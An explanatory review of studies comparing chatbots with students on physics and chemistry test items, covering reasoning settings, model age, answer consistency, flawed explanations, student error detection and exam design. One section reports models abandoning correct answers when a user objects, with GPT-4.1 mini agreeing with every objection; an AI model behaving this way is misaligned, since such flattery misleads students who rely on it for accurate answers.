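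Grouping questions may reduce accuracy more on hard calculations. *REST* (2025) found that putting several problems from a US mathematics competition into one prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 29.1%. A likely reason is that models reason less about each problem. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), grouping questions cut output tokens by 83% to 88%. That paper presents the shorter reasoning as a benefit, because models can overthink easy questions, for instance by treating them as trick questions.

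The format may therefore have lowered the chatbots' chemistry scores, but it explains their profile less convincingly, because every item had the same format. To produce the profile, the format must have lowered scores mainly on a few items. That is plausible for items 6 and 7, which depend on small diagrams and labels. It is less plausible for items 14 and 15, because the chatbots did very well on item 16, which also takes several steps. Giving the chatbots the items one at a time would have tested this directly, but Zeinfeld and colleagues didn't do that.

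### Reasoning off, medium and high

Tufino and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode because OpenAI's software didn't let them set the temperature with it on. They then repeated all 30 runs of each item at two reasoning settings. These are the items that changed most, along with item 4:

| Item | Main type of error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
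| 17 | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 21 | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| 15 | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% | 21% |
| 20 | Picture | 10% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| 16 | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% | 39% |
| 4 | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| Average of all 21 | | 73% | 85% | 86% | 62% |

Most of the physics errors disappeared when reasoning was turned on. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 did worse than the students on seven items. At the medium setting, it did worse only on items 4 and 16. At the high setting, it did worse on four, but on two of those the gap was 6 points or less. The reasoning setting therefore explains most of the items on which this model had looked weaker than students.

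GPT-5.2 gave 168 wrong answers with reasoning off and 89 with reasoning set to high. Of those 89, 67 were on items 4, 16 and 20, which have difficult pictures.

Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning has little effect on items dominated by visual errors, but item 15 is a clear exception. One possible reason is that physics alone determines how the liquid's surface lies on a frictionless slope, so a model that works this out can correct an initial misreading of the drawing. The model can't use physics to work out which way the drone in item 4 is flying.

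They also suggest that too much reasoning can hurt, since scores on items 16 and 20 peaked at the medium setting. But the differences were 7 correct runs against 4 on item 16 and 19 against 15 on item 20, and either could easily be due to chance.

Temperature can also matter for single items. Gemini 3 Flash got item 16 right in 57% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, but in only 23% at 1.0, the setting Google recommends. The students got 39%. Flash's record of beating the students on every item therefore depends on the temperature the researchers chose.

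Extra reasoning seems to matter much less on mostly text-based exams. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the Spanish health exams with the neutral prompt, it scored 93.8% at low effort, 94.0% at medium and 94.8% at high. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Sol made one error on 172 Spanish exam questions both with reasoning off and with it set to medium.

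Small differences in accuracy can matter when a model has to be right every time. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues used, raising GPT-6.2 Astra's effort setting from low to the highest increased its accuracy only from 94.9% to 97.8%, but the share of question groups it solved reliably rose from 74% to 92%.

Readers often can't tell which setting a paper used. Zeinfeld and colleagues used the default settings of each chatbot's website and don't say whether the newer models reasoned before answering. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and found that only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

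### How old are the models?

The newest models in the item-by-item comparisons with students are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, from November and December 2025. By December 2026 they were about a year old, and users could choose GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro within four months, Tufino and colleagues couldn't even repeat their own test on it at another temperature.

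Studies of chatbots are normally published long after the models they test are released. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because in 81% of the journal articles that came out after a successor, the successor was already out when the journal received the article. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that by mid-2026, the newest model in a medical study was on average about a year and a half old at publication. Physics education has similar delays. Bralin and Rebello published their results on o4-mini about 15 months after its release, and Stone and colleagues took about as long with GPT-5.

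Older models could explain some of the chatbots' failures in chemistry, but not all of them. Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled results from six chatbots, three of which date from 2024. If those three always failed item 22 and each generation supplied half of the answer sheets, the newer three would have averaged 48%, twice the pooled 24% but still well below the students' 66%. The same calculation gives the newer models at most 73% on item 15, compared with 78% for the students. On items 6, 7 and 14, however, the newer models could have done better than the students, so the older models could be the whole explanation.

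A recently released model isn't necessarily a strong one. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, models released in July 2026 scored from 64.5% to 95.5%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that many papers test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available.

No published item-by-item comparison with students appears to use a model from the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra got the best score in *TrussTutor-Bench*, 97%, but that result is for the model alone. The nearest substitute compares whole exams. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks 18 Vietnamese national exams by the average marks of human candidates and by the marks of models that include GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The five closed models' rankings had correlations of between −0.14 and 0.22 with the candidates' ranking. The rankings for GPT-5.5 and an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.86.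 This suggests that what is hard for newer models still differs from what is hard for people. But 18 exams are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and whole-exam averages can't show which questions cause the difference.

These are the main studies that compare chatbots with students on individual questions:

| Study | Test | Students | Models | Date | Format | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
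| Zhai and colleagues | 47 NAEP science tasks | US national samples | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Published 2024 | Tasks without images | No reasoning mode |
| Yacobson and colleagues | 120 chemistry exam questions | Over 139,000 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Published 2026 | Hebrew, some with figures | No reasoning mode |
| Zeinfeld and colleagues | 22 chemistry items | 931 | GPT-4o and 5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet | Published June 2026 | Whole test as a PDF, list of answers | Website defaults |
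| Tufino and colleagues | 21 relativity items | 267 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Tested December 2025 to January 2026 | One screenshot at a time, worked answer | On for Gemini; off for GPT-5.2, then rerun with it on |
| García-Hidalgo and colleagues | 828 health exam items | Exam candidates (totals per answer option) | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 models | Exams from January 2026 | Mostly text, images supplied only for medicine | Low, medium and high for GPT-5.2 |

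## When can a chatbot's answers be trusted in teaching and exams?

A chatbot's test score is weaker evidence of untested skills than a student's score is, even when researchers carefully record the model's version and settings. A test covers only a small sample of what a student should know, and the teacher uses the result to judge the rest. A student who gets nearly all the relativity items right can almost certainly read a simple sketch of a river. Skills tend to go together in people, partly because people learn the simple ones first and need them for the harder ones.

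A chatbot's success on hard questions is a poor guide to its success on easy ones, because the order of difficulty for models only loosely matches the order for people. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89% on the relativity inventory but usually misread the sketch of the drone crossing the river. Zeinfeld and colleagues point out that researchers have spent decades working out what can be inferred from people's test results, and that this is far less clear for AI.

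The 89% therefore supports only the claim that this model does well on items much like these. Judging whether it can tutor students in mechanics would require evidence about how well it reads sketches, explains its answers and responds to a student who disagrees.

### Asking again

An obvious way to check a chatbot is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each answer has an independent 73% chance of being right, which was GPT-5.2's average on the relativity inventory with reasoning off. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is then

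10 × 0.73³ × 0.27² + 5 × 0.73⁴ × 0.27 + 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.87

The real gain would be much smaller, because the 73% averages items that the model always got right with items that it nearly always got wrong. Applying the formula to the published results for each of the 21 items separately gives an average of only about 75%. Voting would raise the success rate from 60% to 68% on the pendulum item, but lower it from 43% to 38% on item 21, which the model usually got wrong. It would change nothing on the drone question, which the model never got right.

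Agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, 100 times each, and let it answer only with a letter. On 13 questions it gave the same letter every time, and that letter was right on 11 of them.

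*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) measured consistency in 18 much newer models, using 544 prompts in groups of four (an easy question and its variants). The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a group's four prompts had to be right. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 69% on a single try and 19% on the stricter measure.

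If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, which asking again can't fix.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Many errors are easy to overlook because about 40% of the failures the researchers examined were off by one or had a single wrong element. Expressions of doubt aren't a dependable warning either. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedge when they are right.

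These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. The researchers also did not hold people to the same standard as the models. The human participants answered each original question once and got 91% right, which is below the top models' single-try scores.

Changing a question slightly is a better check than repeating it. When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four prompts in a group, it usually failed only one. Asking a different company's model also helps, but less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. On the drone question, though, Gemini 3 Flash would usually have given a correct second opinion.

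### Right answers with wrong explanations

A student who uses a chatbot as a tutor needs a correct explanation, which multiple-choice scores don't measure. Tufino and colleagues found that some right answers came with a wrong description of the picture. Gemini 3 Pro misdescribed item 15 in 25 of 30 runs but, like Gemini 3 Flash, always chose the right letter. On item 3, all three models misread how the objects were arranged, but the answer didn't depend on the arrangement.

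GPT-5.2 twice misread the diagram in item 2 but still reached the right answer. It described the diagram wrongly at first and then correctly at the end of its reasoning. A student would have read two incompatible descriptions, with nothing to show which one to believe.

A student who checks a chatbot's answer against an answer key and finds it correct has more reason to trust the explanation, even if the explanation is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from errors that sound convincing. Feedback on a question about dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish, which were not in the question. Most students would notice that, but they could believe and remember a fluent, wrong explanation of a statistical concept. Teachers choosing a chatbot tutor should therefore grade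 its explanations, even when the final answer is right.

### Do students notice the errors?

Students can be good at spotting wrong answers when they are asked to check for them. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four short GPT-5.1 solutions, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (8%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21%). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, although the paper at one point describes the reverse.

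This much suspicion is useful when half the solutions are wrong, but less useful when the chatbot is accurate. If 5 of 100 answers were wrong and students judged them at the same rates, they would reject about 25 answers, 20 of them correct. Students who used AI more often were somewhat worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36), but judging four solutions is only a crude measure of skill.

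Errors in longer solutions seem harder to find. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power engineering students looked for three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student reportedly worked through the problem before reading o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to go on.

Students may also notice fewer of a chatbot's errors when they are trying to learn from it than when they are marking its work. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning science and technology online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and the internet. Undetected errors harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

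Practice at criticizing solutions may help students evaluate a chatbot's answers. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) had 24 groups of physics students evaluate o4-mini's solution to a problem about a ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The problem asked for a graph of the ball's height, but the model skipped the numerical calculation and gave only a rough description. Beforehand, 15 groups had solved a simpler problem themselves, and 9 had used guiding questions to criticize an AI solution to it.

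Many of the groups that had only solved the simpler problem accepted the solution because it looked polished, and several others objected to it because of their own misconceptions. The groups that had practiced criticism were more likely to find real flaws, such as the missing calculation and an undefined symbol. The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and they don't report how many groups found each flaw.

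Caution about a chatbot's answer can also have different causes. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, asked 20 trainee physics teachers to judge AI solutions to a problem about the electric field of a charged rod. All 20 solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted one after a single reading. Sixteen leaned toward accepting it after some checks, and four did not accept it. The eight who had at least partly solved the problem checked details such as signs, units and assumptions. The other 12 mostly couldn't follow the integrals, so they had no way to judge the solution. The activity itself encouraged caution, because the trainees began by listing what they would check in a classmate's solution. Since no solution was wrong, the study can't show whether they would have caught an error.

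### How students and teachers decide when to rely on a chatbot

Students often think chatbots are accurate but doubt that they help with learning. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed physics students at Virginia Tech, mostly first-years, before and after a lesson on language models. Before the lesson, 79% agreed that the models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 58% agreed that getting help from one can give them false confidence. Half used one at least weekly to get solutions, and many gave convenience and deadlines as reasons.

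In the lesson, the students used a chatbot to learn how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a source of sound and a listener move relative to each other. The listener moved in this first problem, and nearly everyone got it right. Most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. The students then tried a problem with a moving source, using only their notes, and most got it wrong.

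The Doppler effect requires different formulas for a moving listener and a moving source. Suppose sound travels at 340 meters per second and the source emits 500 hertz. A listener approaching a stationary source at 34 meters per second hears 500 × 374/340 = 550 hertz. If the source approaches a stationary listener at that speed instead, the listener hears 500 × 340/306, or about 556 hertz. A student who uses the first formula for the second case gets 550 and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

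The chatbots' answers to the first problem were mostly right, so the students' mistake was overestimating how much they had learned from those answers. After the lesson, 88% agreed that chatbots can give false confidence. However, only 42 students took the second survey, down from 53 for the first, and the surveys were anonymous, so some of the change may come from who answered. Also, no comparison group learned the first problem from a teacher, and such a group might have been just as overconfident.

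Students can learn from a chatbot even when they are warned that it makes mistakes. *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which students were told that an AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Those who discussed physics misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher afterward than a control group that discussed the history of physics. The gains didn't seem to depend on whether the AI was right, though the researchers call this initial evidence. The trial doesn't show that the warning helped, because the control group also discussed a different topic.

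When a chatbot warns students about every answer, they can't tell from the warnings which answers are wrong. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* found that a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Shorter responses helped learners spot logical errors.

Knowing the subject helps people decide when to rely on a chatbot, but wrong answers mislead experts too. In a programming experiment reported in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students with more expertise were better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 76%. People who saw no suggestions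 made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

Some teachers have made checking AI output part of the lesson. Secondary science teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) considered verification central to trust, and they used AI grading to help students revise rather than for final marks, because the scores were often inconsistent. In *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), seven professors asked students to evaluate AI output critically, and one set exam questions that asked students to find the errors in an AI solution.

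### What happens when a student objects

A student who doubts an answer may tell the chatbot that it is wrong. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, tested how OpenAI's models react to this, using two physics questions and 17 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They inserted a made-up answer into the chat as if the model had given it, then added a user's objection arguing for a different option. They tried every pair of options ten times.

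One question was about a ball on a string that breaks, and the model had to pick the ball's path from a picture. These are some of the results:

| Model and reasoning setting | Right when first asked | Accepts a correct objection | Abandons a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5, low | 53% | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-5, high | 78% | 100% | 8% |

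GPT-4.1 mini agreed with every objection, so its agreement was no evidence that an objection was correct. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning mostly kept its earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Whether an objection was correct made much difference to GPT-5's response only at higher reasoning settings.

The models did better on the other question, which was text only and was about the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp one meter high. The best answer is 3.4 meters per second, the speed of a rolling hollow sphere. The speed would be 4.4 if the ball slid without friction. GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning always chose 4.4 when first asked, but it chose 3.4 in two thirds of the chats with an objection. An objection with a good argument can therefore help a model that has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it.

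These percentages come from only two questions and models from 2025, so they won't carry over to current chatbots, but the practical advice probably will. A student who disagrees with a chatbot's answer should ask it to derive the result again or test it in a simple case, and should judge the argument rather than whether the chatbot changes its answer.

### Should exams use questions that chatbots fail?

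Zeinfeld and colleagues propose using DIF analysis to design tests for students who may use chatbots, with or without permission. A teacher could add items that chatbots tend to fail, such as ones with difficult pictures. This is most attractive for take-home tests, because nobody watches the students and, as Pozniak (2026) notes in *What's a good exam in the AI era?*, software for detecting AI-written work is unreliable.

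Questions that chatbots get wrong today may not protect an exam for long. Turning on reasoning fixed most of GPT-5.2's errors on item 15 of the relativity inventory, so a student could often get the right answer by changing a setting. New models arrive every few months, so a teacher would have to keep testing the questions on them.

Difficult items also give little protection against a student who uses a chatbot selectively. If the average student on the chemistry test used the chatbots only on the 14 items where the chatbots outscored students, and worked alone on the other 8, the expected score would rise from 71% to 87%. This assumes that the student knows which items to use a chatbot for, but a student who has heard that chatbots misread pictures could make a fair guess. Even on a test of only the other 8 items, the chatbots' pooled score would have been 52%.

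Items chosen because chatbots fail them may be unfair to some students. A small, cluttered or ambiguous drawing is harder for students with visual impairments, and subtle wording is harder for students who are still learning the language. A student who can't see a drawing is usually given a description in words, but a chatbot can use that description too. In the olympiad experiment by Zhao and others, models did about as well with a description as with the image. Anyone who uses DIF to choose items that chatbots fail should also check those items for differences between groups of students.

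Item 17, on the conservation of mass, is one of the easiest for chatbots, but it reveals a mistake that about half the students make. Removing it would make the test harder to cheat on but less useful to the teacher. Teachers could make better use of the DIF results by identifying items like this and asking them in class.

### Supervised tests and oral explanation

When a test is supervised, teachers can choose questions for what they reveal about students, without considering what chatbots can do. Tufino and colleagues recommend giving concept inventories in person, because a take-home inventory no longer reliably measures what students understand.

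Rose Luckin, a professor emerita at University College London who has long worked on AI in education, told Pozniak that supervised written exams certify students in "the skill of working without the tools they will use every day". She prefers assessments in which students explain their reasoning aloud, defend a position under questioning, and produce work in stages. Alex Scharaschkin, head of assessment research at the English exam board AQA, expects formal exams to keep a large traditional component, but sees room for more spoken assessment and for testing whether students use AI sensibly.

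An oral exam can reveal more about students' understanding than their multiple-choice answers can. A teacher could ask the students who solved the first Doppler problem what would change if the source moved, and find out within a minute whether they understood the formula. But examining 300 students for ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Each student also answers only a few questions, so the result depends more on which questions come up and who asks them. Oral exams can also disadvantage students who stammer or are very anxious.

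For a large course, a supervised written test for everyone seems the better basis for grades. Short conversations are most useful for work done at home, when the teacher needs to know whether a student can explain what they handed in. This is a judgment about benefits and drawbacks rather than a finding, since Pozniak reports expert opinion, not a trial comparing the two.

### Checks for different kinds of questions

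The errors that researchers have found suggest a different check for each kind of question:

| Kind of question | Common error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, text only | A plausible but wrong explanation | Compare the explanation with a textbook |
| Sketch with directions or perspective | Misread direction or position | Ask for a description of the picture and compare it with the picture |
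| Graph or objects to count | A value or count that is slightly off | Read one value or count the objects yourself |
| Technical term or unstated condition | Wrong meaning or assumption | Replace the term with plain words, state the condition and ask again |
| Familiar problem with a change | The answer to the familiar version | Ask how the change affects the solution |
| Long calculation | Wrong sign or assumption early on | Check the first equation, then units and simple cases |
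| Molecular structure | A group in the wrong position | Compare every atom and bond with a reliable drawing |

A chatbot's answer can depend heavily on whether the problem states every condition. Borse and colleagues gave o4-mini the problem about the ball in the bowl with and without the words "at its rim", which give the ball's starting position. It produced a correct numerical solution with those words but typically made numerical errors without them.

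Checking the mathematics won't always reveal that a chatbot has misread a picture. In the charged-rod problem that Suárez and González used, the field is evaluated at a distance d from one end of the rod, at a right angle to it. The component of the electric field perpendicular to the rod is kQ/(d√(d² + L²)), where Q is the charge, L is the rod's length and k is a constant. Far from the rod, this becomes kQ/d², the field of a single point charge. Very close to the rod, it becomes kQ/(dL).

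Suppose a chatbot misreads the drawing and places the point in line with the rod, at the same distance from its end. The field strength there is kQ/(d(d + L)), which has the right units and gives the same two results in the simple cases, but is about 30% too small when d equals L. A student who checked only the units and the simple cases would accept it, but could find the mistake by checking where the chatbot had placed the point.
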